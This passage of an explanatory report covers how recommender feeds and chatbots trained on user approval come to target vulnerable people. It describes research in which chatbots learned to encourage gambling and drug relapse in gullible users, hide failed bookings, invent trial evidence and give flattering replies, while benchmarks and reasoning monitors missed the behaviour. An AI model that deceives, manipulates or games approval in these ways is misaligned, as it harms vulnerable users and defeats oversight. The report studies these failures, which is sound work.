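*Blurring the Boundaries*, by contrast, found no such pattern on TikTok. Over a month, participants received an average of 5,871 videos, of which 39 promoted eating disorders and 139 were about recovery. People with more severe symptoms did not receive significantly more of either kind, whether measured by number of videos or by share of the feed.

The two studies may be compatible. They covered different platforms, and Meta counted a much wider range of content, including images that merely drew attention to bodies. Meta also grouped people by how they felt after using its product, while the TikTok study measured symptoms of a disorder. But the TikTok finding counts against the simple explanation that a feed detects illness and responds with more dangerous videos.

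However, people who received many recovery videos also tended to receive many that promoted eating disorders. The rank correlation was 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement, and it was still 0.81 after the researchers adjusted for the total number of videos each person received. Someone who watches recovery videos to get better may therefore receive harmful ones as well, perhaps because the topics, hashtags and audiences overlap.

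This experience may be distressing even if it is uncommon. In *'Falling down the rabbit hole'*, Parnell, Hunt and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people in Britain aged 18 to 25 with experience of disordered eating, to learn what it is like to receive a lot of this content on TikTok. Interviews like these can show in detail what the experience is like, but not how common it is.

Few researchers have been able to examine TikTok's recommendation algorithm. According to the review *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, the most common way to study eating disorder content on the platform is to categorize a sample of videos by theme. This method describes what is available on TikTok but doesn't explain why a particular person was shown it.

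### Seeking, similarity matching and exploration

A teenager's feed can fill up with diet videos in at least three ways. She may search for them or follow the people who make them. The system may recommend them because it already predicts that she will watch, based on similar videos she has watched or on viewers with similar histories. Or it may show her a diet video when it can't yet predict how she will react, then show her more after she watches to the end. Only the third case involves exploration, but the resulting feed may look the same in all three.

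A hypothetical calculation shows how much of Meta's result matching alone could explain. Suppose half of every teenager's feed is unpersonalised, and 3.3 percent of the videos in that half are related to eating disorders. The other half copies the mix of videos the teenager has responded to so far. A teenager who responds to eating disorder videos no more than to any others will continue to see them as 3.3 percent of the feed.

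Now take a teenager who is 1.83 times as likely to respond to them. Her personalised half gradually fills with more of them, until their share of the whole feed, s, settles where

s = 0.5 × 0.033 + 0.5 × 1.83s / (1.83s + 1 − s)

The solution is about 10.4 percent, almost exactly the figure Meta found. A less than twofold difference in response has become a more than threefold difference in exposure, although the system never ran a trial to test whether she was vulnerable.

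In this example, the unpersonalised half of the feed supplies the first harmful videos but also dilutes the later ones. If only 40 percent of the feed were unpersonalised, the harmful share would rise to about 21 percent. Variety can therefore limit how much of the feed exploits a user's weakness, much as it limited polarisation in Lankireddy and colleagues' simulation.

The calculation shows that Meta's figures could arise without exploration, or any inference beyond "people who watched this also watched that", but it doesn't prove that Instagram works this way. Such matching can still be harmful, because it can use a vulnerability as effectively as a bandit algorithm does, and an unhappy teenager may watch such videos without wanting more of them.

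A company could isolate the effect of exploration by randomly assigning users to different amounts of it, much as Google did, and comparing outcomes among users who were already vulnerable. Su and colleagues did not report results for such a group.

### What the lawsuits have disclosed

Lawsuits in the United States have revealed internal company documents that researchers could not otherwise see. In November 2025, a group of school districts filed *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief against Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google. The districts accuse each company of knowing that its platform harmed young people and failing to take reasonable care. The brief presents only the districts' side, and they chose the documents to support their case.

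A CNN report carried by RNZ (2025) quotes Meta researchers who compared Instagram to a drug in an internal chat and called themselves "basically pushers". It also quotes a TikTok report stating that minors lack the "executive mental function to control their screen time". If the quotations are fair, staff knew of a weakness that a whole age group shares. But the quotations concern compulsive use, and they don't show an algorithm picking out particular teenagers who were grieving or unhappy.

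According to KIVI-TV's *Meta ignored child safety red flags, court filing alleges*, the filings also allege that Meta knew how easily self-harm and eating-disorder content spread on its platforms. In a deposition reported by Shepparton News, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, discussed a 2021 user survey in which about 8 percent of those aged 13 to 15 said they had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to do so on Instagram. The survey relied on users' own reports, not a review of posts, and the figure doesn't show whether vulnerable teenagers saw more than others.

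Meta opposed unsealing internal documents, according to Horwitz's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025). AP's *Meta defends its child safety efforts* (2026) reports that the company insists it has a long history of protecting its youngest users. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*, based on documents unredacted later, says that Meta rebuffed internal efforts to study how social media affects teenagers' health. If so, the company may lack much of the evidence that would settle the question.

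The courts have not resolved the question either. In February 2026, a federal judge's *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* let a Kentucky school district's case continue towards trial without deciding who was right. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *States file lawsuits against social media companies*, the four companies then settled for a total of $27 million, and the next school-district trial is expected in early 2027.

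In a separate trial, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 US states that it had deliberately designed features that addict children (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The settlement came about a week into the trial, so the jury never ruled on causation.

Under the proposed deal, Meta will set a hard daily time limit for children, stop push notifications during school hours, limit the display of "like" counts and introduce controls on harmful material about eating disorders and self-harm. None of the measures that Ortutay lists changes how the recommender learns from behaviour. Content controls could still prevent much of the damage, since the recommender can't show blocked videos. But the controls will work only if Meta can now detect far more of this material than it could in its own study.

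A court can also hold a company liable without the proof a scientist would want. The school districts argue in their brief that they don't have to rule out every alternative cause to get past Section 230, the law that protects American platforms from liability for what users post. They also argue that juries routinely decide cases in which several causes acted together. A verdict for the districts in 2027 could therefore leave open how much of the harm came from recommendations, and how much of that share came from exploration.

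### Does the material harm the people who see it?

Court filings covered in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describe an internal study called Project Mercury, which Meta ran with the survey company Nielsen in 2020. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The plaintiffs allege that Meta then shut the research down.

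An experiment in which people stop using a service is better evidence of cause than a survey that compares heavy and light users. But the participants knew they had given up Facebook, which may have influenced their answers. Facebook raised a broader objection to its own earlier research on teenagers, saying in notes attached to the slides that the results reflected participants' subjective perceptions and that the method could not evaluate causal claims about health. This objection applies most strongly to surveys that ask people to judge how social media affects them.

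The review *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come* reports mixed results on body image. One meta-analysis pooled the results of experiments that showed people content about ideal bodies, and found that seeing it harmed body image. The harm appeared greater with TikTok videos than with Instagram photographs. Another meta-analysis found no significant link between body image and how often, how long or how intensively people use short videos.

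Both can be true if the effect depends on what people watch. An hour of cooking videos and an hour of extreme dieting videos count equally as screen time, and an average over everyone may hide harm to a few people. According to the review, research increasingly suggests that the type of content matters more than the time spent. However, the experiments assigned videos to participants, while a recommender selects them according to each person's reactions. Some participants had to watch videos they would normally have scrolled past, and lingering on a video didn't change what they were shown next.

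In Project Mercury, people's mood improved after a week without Facebook. The break removed recommended posts, news from friends, arguments and notifications all at once, so the improvement can't show which of them had been causing harm.

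## What happens when a chatbot is trained on simulated users' approval?

By simulating users, researchers can decide which ones are vulnerable, retrain a system and see what changes, which outsiders can't do with a real platform's users and recommender. Williams and colleagues used this approach with chatbots in their experiments on gameable users, which appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

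### The training loop

The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already given safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to new simulated users, and a second language model rated its replies on a 1-to-10 scale from the user's point of view. The researchers counted the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and discarded the rest.

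They then updated the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the rejected ones less likely. KTO doesn't need to compare two replies to the same message, so it suits the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data that companies get for free. The next round used the updated chatbot, and training continued until the ratings stopped rising.

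The researchers chose four uses where they expected problems. Another language model wrote roughly 130,000 opening situations, and no training run used the same one twice, so the chatbot had to learn general tactics.

| Setting | Simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants approval for a harmful habit, such as gambling, theft or drug use | To encourage the habit, sometimes with practical tips |
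| Booking | Wants a ticket and can't see that the booking tool has failed | To say the booking worked, talk the user out of it, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political position | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

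In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards was thinking of selling the pharmacy's medication to buy more cards. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised the pharmacist to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice.

### How random sampling found the harmful replies

KTO has no exploration rule, so the chatbot could try new things only through the random sampling of text. Before training, it gave almost no harmful replies outside the advice setting, and the replies that would have scored highest often went directly against its safety training. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds, which surprised the researchers.

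The chatbot could reach extreme replies gradually, because slightly more lenient replies already scored slightly better. If leniency varies along a bell curve and users always rate the more lenient reply higher, the top-rated sixteenth of replies averages about two standard deviations above the mean. If each round of training moves the chatbot's average halfway to that level and leaves the spread unchanged, five rounds raise the average by about five standard deviations. The original chatbot would have written a reply at least that lenient roughly once in two million tries.

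These numbers are invented, but they show why a low rate of harmful replies before training gives limited protection. In the therapy setting, encouragement could earn a better rating at every small step, unlike the slow attachment in the companion-app example.

### When only 2 percent of users are gameable

In the first experiments, every user was gameable. This is reasonable for booking, since nobody can see a hidden error, but not for therapy, where many people would rather hear a difficult truth. So Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. When the user was a gameable overspender, they instructed the model rating the replies that this user wanted the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. For other overspenders, they instructed it that the user wanted the chatbot to advise against overspending.

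The chatbot also received the notes that made gameable users sound gullible or dependent and other users sound independent. When only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while still giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else.

The researchers gave a chatbot trained with users of whom 10 percent were gameable two versions of notes on a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and feared falling asleep at work. The versions differed only in the character traits they gave him. When the notes described him as taking the therapist's words as absolute truth, the chatbot told him to take a small hit. When they described him as willing to examine what his addiction had done to his family, it praised his three days of sobriety and suggested exercise or meditation.

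The chatbot harmed gameable users almost as much when they were rare as when they were common. In a post about the work, the researchers suggest that the number of gameable conversations matters more than their share of all conversations. Similarly, a language model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up less than 5 percent of its training data.

The chatbot didn't need descriptions of gullibility, as the favourite-colour test showed. Two further tests removed the notes and left only the wording of the messages. When the wording made gameable users fairly easy to recognise, for example because they were already making excuses for the habit, the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the notes. When the two groups' wording was barely distinguishable, the chatbot struggled to tell them apart using a single message but had no trouble over two turns.

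Because half the users in these follow-ups were gameable, the chatbot had many more chances to learn the cue and lost less reward from wrong guesses than it would have if almost everyone disliked the harmful reply. The 2 percent result depends on notes that made it nearly obvious who was gameable, and Williams and colleagues didn't test a faint cue with a tiny minority of gameable users.

### Anonymous raters and identifiable users

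Companies have traditionally paid people to rate chatbot replies. The chatbot normally has no information about the person who will rate its replies, so training can find only tactics that work on raters on average. The companion app without user features also had no information about individual users, and it dropped the flattering reply because the majority's feedback outweighed the vulnerable minority's.

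Switching from paid raters to users changes the amount of data, but also means the chatbot has just read messages from the person who will judge it and may have stored notes on them. It can then learn a tactic that works on a few people and use it only on them.

Paid raters offer only partial protection. They share some weaknesses with everyone else, such as being unable to see everything the software did. And if they write the messages themselves, as some companies have asked them to, those messages can reveal something about them.

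### Why safety data and filtering didn't fix it

Adding safety training did not stop the chatbot from learning the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues mixed two public collections of safety data into every round, where they made up as much as 75 percent of the training data. Harm fell slightly in some settings.

They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data. They tried a simple instruction, a long list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the rejected replies as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best.

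In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had gone through, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead. One user who wanted to fly to Bali had mentioned a worry about mischievous monkeys. After the flight search failed, the chatbot planned to suggest other dates or destinations with fewer monkeys, and its plan didn't mention the failed search. A user who then decides against Bali may never learn that there was a problem, whereas a traveller with a false confirmation will find out by the time they reach the airport.

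The filter failed for different reasons in different settings. In therapy and politics, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, but training on the ones it let through still made the chatbot more harmful. The filter removed conversations that scored above 2 on a five-point harm scale, which was roughly the score the judge had given the untrained chatbot in therapy conversations. Suppose two replies score 1.2 and 1.8, so both pass. If users prefer the second, training moves the chatbot towards it, and the next step in that direction takes the score above 2. By the end of therapy training, the judge was rejecting almost every conversation.

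That rejection rate is a useful warning sign, because a company that inspected only its filtered data would see mild conversations even as the share of rejected conversations climbed towards 100 percent. The result also suggests that the judge would be more useful for blocking therapy replies before users see them than for cleaning the training data.

In booking and advice, the judge missed much of the harm, even though it had access to the failed booking attempts and its instructions gave hiding an error as an example of deception. A better judge might help. In their study of assistants with hidden sales goals, Jiang and colleagues tested how well language models could identify replies that used a customer's situation as leverage. Models without special training averaged at most 62 percent accuracy, where guessing would have scored 50. Detectors trained for the task reached 79 percent, but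 did worse on kinds of vulnerability that were missing from their training. Better detection would not prevent the drift seen in therapy, where the judge had detected the harm.

### Why the benchmarks missed it

Williams and colleagues ran their trained chatbots through standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. One sycophancy test measures whether the chatbot gives in when a user follows a quiz question with a remark such as "I think the answer is" and a wrong answer. Another measures whether the chatbot's feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions is more positive when the user claims to have written them. The toxicity test measures how offensive the chatbot's endings are when it completes unfinished sentences.

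Even the chatbots trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model. Those trained with 2 percent gameable users scored no differently from it. The quiz questions came with no notes about a gullible user, so they didn't trigger the behaviour the chatbots had learned to associate with those notes.

Security researchers call a hidden response to a particular trigger a backdoor, and usually study ones that an attacker has planted. Here, ordinary training on approval produced something similar. When a reader of the post asked what would happen if the tests included the notes that marked someone as gameable, the researchers guessed that the scores would get much worse and said they would try it. But this check works only if the tester knows which cue to add, and a tester is unlikely to think of one like a favourite colour.

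Adding safety data improved the therapy chatbot's benchmark scores without removing its harmful behaviour, so a company that relied on those scores might have released a chatbot that only looked safer than the original.

The chatbot's written reasoning was also a poor guide to its behavior, and a monitor would have found only a few open admissions of manipulation in it. When the researchers asked the chatbot to explain its aims before replying, it nearly always described the harmful advice as good for the user. According to the notes in one extreme test, thousands of doctors were certain a man would die if he took methamphetamine, yet 19 of 20 replies recommended it. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, though they caution that such text may not reflect how the model arrives at its answer.

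### Are the simulated users realistic enough?

The researchers built the users' weakness into the simulation. They told the rating model what gameable users wanted to hear and, in the therapy and advice settings, that users hated it when the chatbot refused to engage with them. In the advice setting, users who took the risk always had a good experience. In the booking setting, the booking tool always failed, and the researchers told the chatbot that users wouldn't know about an error unless it told them. The experiments show how training on such reactions changes a chatbot, but they can't show how common those reactions are among real users.

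Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, but argue that the 2 percent result makes this matter less, because only a small minority of users has to react like the gameable simulated ones. People do sometimes reward a chatbot for agreeing with them, or give a thumbs-up before the harm becomes apparent. This is a good answer to the objection that most people aren't like the simulated users, but a weaker one to the objection that real feedback is noisier. A gameable simulated user rates every conversation and consistently favours encouragement, while a real one may leave a thumbs-up only once a month, or for some unrelated reason.

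*PRISM-X* (2026) found that, from the start, simulated users were more sycophantic and more relationship-seeking than real users. In real conversations, the user and the chatbot each made the other more sycophantic, but in simulated ones the chatbot became less sycophantic when the user became more so. Long simulated conversations may therefore miss the escalation that would worry critics of companion apps. This problem affects Williams and colleagues' therapy and politics settings less, because the chatbot gives only one reply in them.

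Some gains from training on simulated audiences carry over to real people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models with about 8 billion parameters each to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. Real people then chose one trained model's product descriptions over those of its original version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent. Training raised that model's rate of misrepresenting products only from 2.28 to 2.60 percent, so deception can't explain most of the preference. Across all tasks, the rate of harmful content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons and fell in the other two.

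Williams and colleagues didn't test real users because repeated releases would have been expensive and, in settings like these, possibly unethical. They point instead to a user study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human ratings produced similar effects in less sensitive tasks. That study supports the claim that training can teach a model to mislead people, but because its raters were outsiders judging answers, it doesn't test whether a chatbot learns to pick out vulnerable people.

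### Newer models and stronger training

Llama-3-8B was small even in 2024, but Williams and colleagues found the same general pattern in three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters. In the closest follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens trained 11 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in adapted versions of the therapy, advice and politics settings. Half the users were gameable, and the researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated those users than the rest.

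In therapy, larger models learned less of this selective harm, but in advice and politics they learned more. The rank correlation between size and harm was −0.84 in therapy and +0.81 in advice. To find out why, the researchers gradually made the advice setting more like the therapy one. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and harm. The link reversed only when they also removed differences in writing style, which left explicit notes as the model's only way to recognise gameable users.

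Larger models therefore seem to become more cautious when a user is explicitly described as vulnerable, but they are also better at using subtle signs such as a craving for validation. This fits the earlier finding that a favourite colour was a more dangerous cue than the word "gullible". The pattern is a concern for companion apps, whose users are rarely described to the model as vulnerable.

Eshuijs and colleagues also used a different training method, GRPO, which generates several replies to the same message (five in their study) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a harmful reply has a 1 percent chance of appearing, a group of five contains one about 5 percent of the time, while 160 conversations contain at least one about 80 percent of the time. The researchers argue that safety training therefore limits what GRPO can explore. Two 7-billion-parameter models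 without safety training did become much more harmful in therapy than their safety-trained counterparts. But GRPO also gets many chances to produce a harmful reply over a full run. The researchers trained only with GRPO, so their suggestion that other methods bypass this protection is an inference.

Good behaviour before training was weak evidence that a model would stay safe. Three of the models treated the two groups the same at first, but one of them, with 4 billion parameters, became more selectively harmful in the therapy setting than the smallest models in its family. Most safety benchmarks also didn't predict which models would become harmful. A sycophancy benchmark did so reliably only in the advice setting, where the harmful tactic closely resembled what it measured.

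The problem has persisted with longer conversations and stronger training. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained newer Qwen3 models to act as prosecutors in historical London trials. The reward depended on how far a simulated juror had moved towards conviction after three exchanges. Against a juror who began almost convinced of the defendant's innocence, the models went from inventing about one piece of evidence per trial to more than six. They also invented more facts when selling houses and giving nutrition advice, tasks they hadn't been trained on.

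The best remedy in that study combined instructions about acceptable tactics, a few honest examples and a penalty for dishonesty. Teaching the models to recognise invented evidence didn't reliably help. The models were rewarded for changing the juror's belief, not for winning approval, and the juror wasn't emotionally vulnerable, so the experiment extends the result on deception more than the one on targeting.

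*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) also trained chatbots over whole conversations with simulated users. The reward kept rising after the score on a separate evaluation began to fall. One trick the chatbots learned was to ask many questions. Eshuijs and colleagues likewise found that asking the user questions earned higher ratings in therapy. Such questions are often harmless, and they show that a chatbot can also please a gameable user without encouraging the habit.

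The damage can also spread beyond the users whose feedback caused it. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that training on conversations with simulated users made a model less honest in general, even though only 10 percent of those users were biased. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports the same effect and warns that simulated preferences may not reflect how inconsistent real ones are. General dishonesty is easier to detect than harm aimed at a few people, because a test can reveal it without including the cue that triggers the targeted harm.

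Researchers have reproduced the broad result with other models and training methods, and the selective harm with an even split of users. The 2 percent figure still comes only from the original therapy experiment with Llama-3-8B. None of these training experiments used a model close to today's strongest, and the newest models may be safer to begin with. When Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol a hidden sales goal, it pushed that goal in at most 2.1 percent of replies, while the Gemini models did so in more than 86 percent. But that test measured obedience to an instruction, so it provides little evidence of how these models would change after thousands of rounds of training on user approval.

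Simulated approval is also becoming a training method. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes simulated users that rate each reply, and uses those ratings to train assistants over several turns. A developer who trains this way can teach a chatbot to use emotional vulnerabilities before any real person has used the product.

A different reward can make the same kind of loop beneficial. *TherapyGym* (2026) trained a therapy chatbot with simulated patients but rewarded clinical skill and safety instead of the patients' approval. Human raters' score for the chatbot's skill rose from 0.15 to 0.57, and their measure of its safety violations fell from 0.38 to 0.20. *TherapyGym* used language models to supply the rewards because continuous scoring by people would have cost too much, and it built a separate set of expert therapists' ratings to check them.

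## What happens when companies train chatbots on live user reactions?

Williams and colleagues had to invent the users who approved of harmful replies, but Meta and OpenAI have trained chatbots on the reactions of real people and described the results. Their accounts are good evidence of how real users' approval changes a chatbot on average, but say almost nothing about the people most at risk.

### Training on heart reactions

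Users of Meta's assistant can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. Han and colleagues chose hearts as a training reward partly because people who gave them tended to come back. New users whose rate of giving hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5 percent for thumbs-up. These are only correlations, and a good mood may make someone more likely both to give hearts and to return.

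One reply in a thousand gets a heart, and these replies are concentrated in personal writing, recommendations and bonding with the AI. People also often use hearts to close a conversation warmly. The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies, 100,000 of them with hearts, to predict which replies would get one. When they used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had seen in A/B tests. Meta can therefore estimate how users will react to a new model before any user sees it.

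Next, they trained three versions of the same chatbot. All three earned reward for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), as scored by models trained on expert raters' choices. The versions differed only in the weight on predicted hearts.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts in the live test | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
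| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts in the live test. The 28 percent increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. Han and colleagues' own scores for helpfulness and safety both got worse, although they write in their summary that the training maintained both. They consider some trade-off unavoidable and prefer the version with a weight of 0.1.

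The most visible change was a more cheerful tone with more exclamation marks, while the length of replies barely changed. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it gave a high score to a reply that told the user to "know you're loved". Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where one would expect to find lonely users.

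The reward model also gave lower scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that turns them down. Filtering these cases out of the training data barely helped, so the researchers kept them and relied on the separate safety reward. That reward was based on examples of people trying to misuse the chatbot, so it probably would not penalise a warm reply that encourages a lonely person to withdraw from friends.

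### "Bye! Sending love!"

The version with the highest weight on hearts began to say goodbye for no reason. People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one, and training on hearts made farewells more common. When a user typed gibberish, the chatbot sometimes answered with one farewell after another. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

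This is an example of what engineers call reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in a way its designers didn't want. The users had been thanking the chatbot for a pleasant conversation, and training taught it to repeat the words that happened to accompany the thanks. A stray "bye" is trivial compared with encouraging a drug relapse, but this case was measured in a live product, and it shows that real people's approval can teach a chatbot a habit nobody requested.

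The habit was also easy to find, because staff could count how often a word appeared. Han and colleagues admit that reading examples and running a sentiment classifier can miss subtler changes. They add that the problem is harder than usual because users, not researchers, define what this reward measures.

### Human raters and predicted continuation

Meta took a more cautious approach with the characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* describes 15 versions of the underlying model, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it. Meta ran a week-long A/B test of each post-launch version against the model then in use.

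The tests had two main measures. Engagement breadth is the average share of days on which users were active. Engagement depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among those who were active at all. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in breadth for version 14 and 19.4 percent in depth for version 13. The researchers count seven of the eight public versions as improvements. Four of those seven clearly raised both measures, based on the researchers' confidence intervals.

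The main reward came from trained human raters, who read a character's description and a conversation, then picked the more engaging of two possible replies. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to these choices and used its scores in reinforcement learning. Raters often disagreed about what was engaging. A model trained on their choices agreed with about 71 percent of the verdicts that three raters reached unanimously, but with only about 60 percent of those from a single randomly chosen rater.

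Users' own behaviour had a smaller role. One model predicted whether a person would write again within ten minutes, and another predicted whether they would give a thumbs-up. The team decided that both predictions were too easy to game to use directly as rewards, so it used them to help choose which generated replies would become training examples. A reply likely to keep someone writing therefore had a better chance of shaping the next version of the chatbot.

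This design provides some of the protection that anonymous raters offered in the simulated experiments, because a rater who isn't lonely won't necessarily prefer the reply that works on a lonely user. However, the raters judged how engaging a reply was, not whether it was good for anyone. The A/B tests also created an outer feedback loop from users' behaviour by showing the company which versions kept people active.

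### Choosing prompts where the reply matters

The team also had to decide which conversations to train on. A common method is to pick those where the chatbot's replies score badly on average. But long conversations received lower scores regardless of the quality of the reply, so this method over-represented role-play and romantic conversations fourfold.

So the researchers generated several replies to each prompt and favoured prompts whose replies varied widely in score. For example, if three replies to one prompt score 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and three replies to another score 0.5, 2.0 and 3.5, both sets average 2.0, but the choice of reply makes much difference only for the second prompt. A model trained by reinforcing above-average replies can therefore learn more from the second prompt.

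Asghari and colleagues also directed their training towards informative cases, but they chose replies for which a hundred predictors gave different predictions. Score variance can be high even when the reward model predicts with high confidence that one reply will engage people and another won't. If messages from distressed users produce such a spread, selecting for high variance will pick more of them. But this selection method replaced one that had concentrated heavily on romance, so its overall effect on vulnerable users could have been good or bad.

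In an A/B test, training a chatbot on prompts from users of its latest version, instead of prompts from earlier versions, raised engagement depth by 10.6 percent and breadth by 1.6 percent. A company that wants engagement therefore has a reason to keep training on recent prompts.

### Version 12 and the 65 percent ceiling

Before a release, the team calculated a win rate, the share of prompts on which the reward model scored the new version's reply higher than the old one's, with 50 percent meaning no difference. Version 12 reached 70.7 percent on prompts from users, the highest of any version, but only 43.7 percent on prompts from internal testers. In the live test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9 percent.

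The researchers concluded that they had overfitted. The chatbot had learned to produce replies that the reward model scored highly, including kinds of reply on which the reward model's predictions were unreliable. The researchers capped the win rate at 65 percent, with 60 percent as the ideal, and began to treat a large gap between the two sets of prompts as a warning.

According to the paper, versions 13 to 15 stayed within the win-rate ceiling. But its results table gives version 14 a win rate of 68.1 percent under the reward model used in training, and 64.0 percent under a second model that compares replies directly. Version 14 also had the largest gain in breadth, and version 11 had succeeded with a win rate of 66.5 percent. The gap between win rates on user and internal prompts looks like a better warning sign than a high win rate, since no other version had a win rate on internal prompts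 as low as version 12's.

Either way, the ceiling protects the company from training that stops raising engagement. It wouldn't catch a version that raised engagement by making isolated people more dependent, because that would count as success by this measure.

### The missing results for vulnerable users

Neither Meta paper reports effects on vulnerable users. Han and colleagues come closest by breaking down their results by type of conversation, but they don't identify lonely or distressed people or examine whether the extra hearts came from them. *CharacterFlywheel* describes safety classifiers, manual reviews and tests by people trying to provoke unsafe replies. These can stop the worst messages, but they don't measure how users fared.

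The same average gain can come from very different outcomes for individual users. Suppose every active user had sent the same number of messages before version 13. A 19.4 percent rise could mean that everybody sent 19.4 percent more, or that 2 percent of them sent almost eleven times as many while the other 98 percent changed nothing. The second case is extreme, but the published average doesn't rule it out.

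A week-long test is also short. It could reward a style that is still new, and miss both any harm that develops slowly and the kind of fading appeal that Kirk and colleagues found over four weeks.

### Learning from conversations and personal histories

Heart and thumb reactions carry little information, so Meta researchers have also tried to learn from what users write. Jin and colleagues used two methods. In the first, when a user asks for a change, such as more statistics, the model rewrites its answer, and training then favours the rewrite over the original. In the second, a language model summarises a person's past conversations into a profile, or persona, which a reward model uses to score possible replies.

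The profile helps the chatbot serve users whose preferences differ from the majority's. Of 5,000 users whose histories the researchers examined, 84.5 percent preferred a serious, formal tone and only 4.9 percent a casual, friendly one. A single chatbot trained on everyone's approval would be formal with all of them. Contextual learning brought the same benefit to the invented companion app, along with the same danger. If someone's history shows that they respond well to flattery, an accurate summary of their preferences will include it.

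User feedback also needed heavy filtering because some of it was harmful, inconsistent or of poor quality. In an automated evaluation of how well replies suited users, the rewriting method gained 23.4 points with filtering and 2.5 without it. One filter discarded any rewrite that the reward model scored below the original. That should remove many bad rewrites. But the reward model takes the user's profile into account, so a rewrite that appealed to a weakness recorded there could pass.

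The experiment used stored ChatGPT conversations from a public collection called WildChat, so no one interacted with a chatbot that was learning about them. Jin and colleagues expect major gains from using the method in a continually updated product.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI unintentionally showed how user approval can affect a chatbot. An update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with people too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

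OpenAI combines several reward signals during reinforcement learning, including correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable replies, so it probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. The company had also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of users, and it saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse.

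The checks before release failed. Automated evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in the A/B test liked the model, and OpenAI gave their approval more weight than the testers' impressions.

OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was concerned enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good.

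This is stronger evidence than a simulation would be that live approval can help push a widely used chatbot towards harmful replies. The effect of the thumbs-up signal alone is less certain, because OpenAI changed several things at once, published no test that separated them, and described its assessment as early. The model also became sycophantic in general, and nothing in the account shows that it had learned to pick out vulnerable people, although its memory of users could have made that possible.

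Some critics would leave such signals out altogether. In a comment reproduced in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, said that including any thumbs-up data is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI concluded more narrowly that staff must interpret feedback and be willing to overrule it.

### Do people reward replies that harm them?

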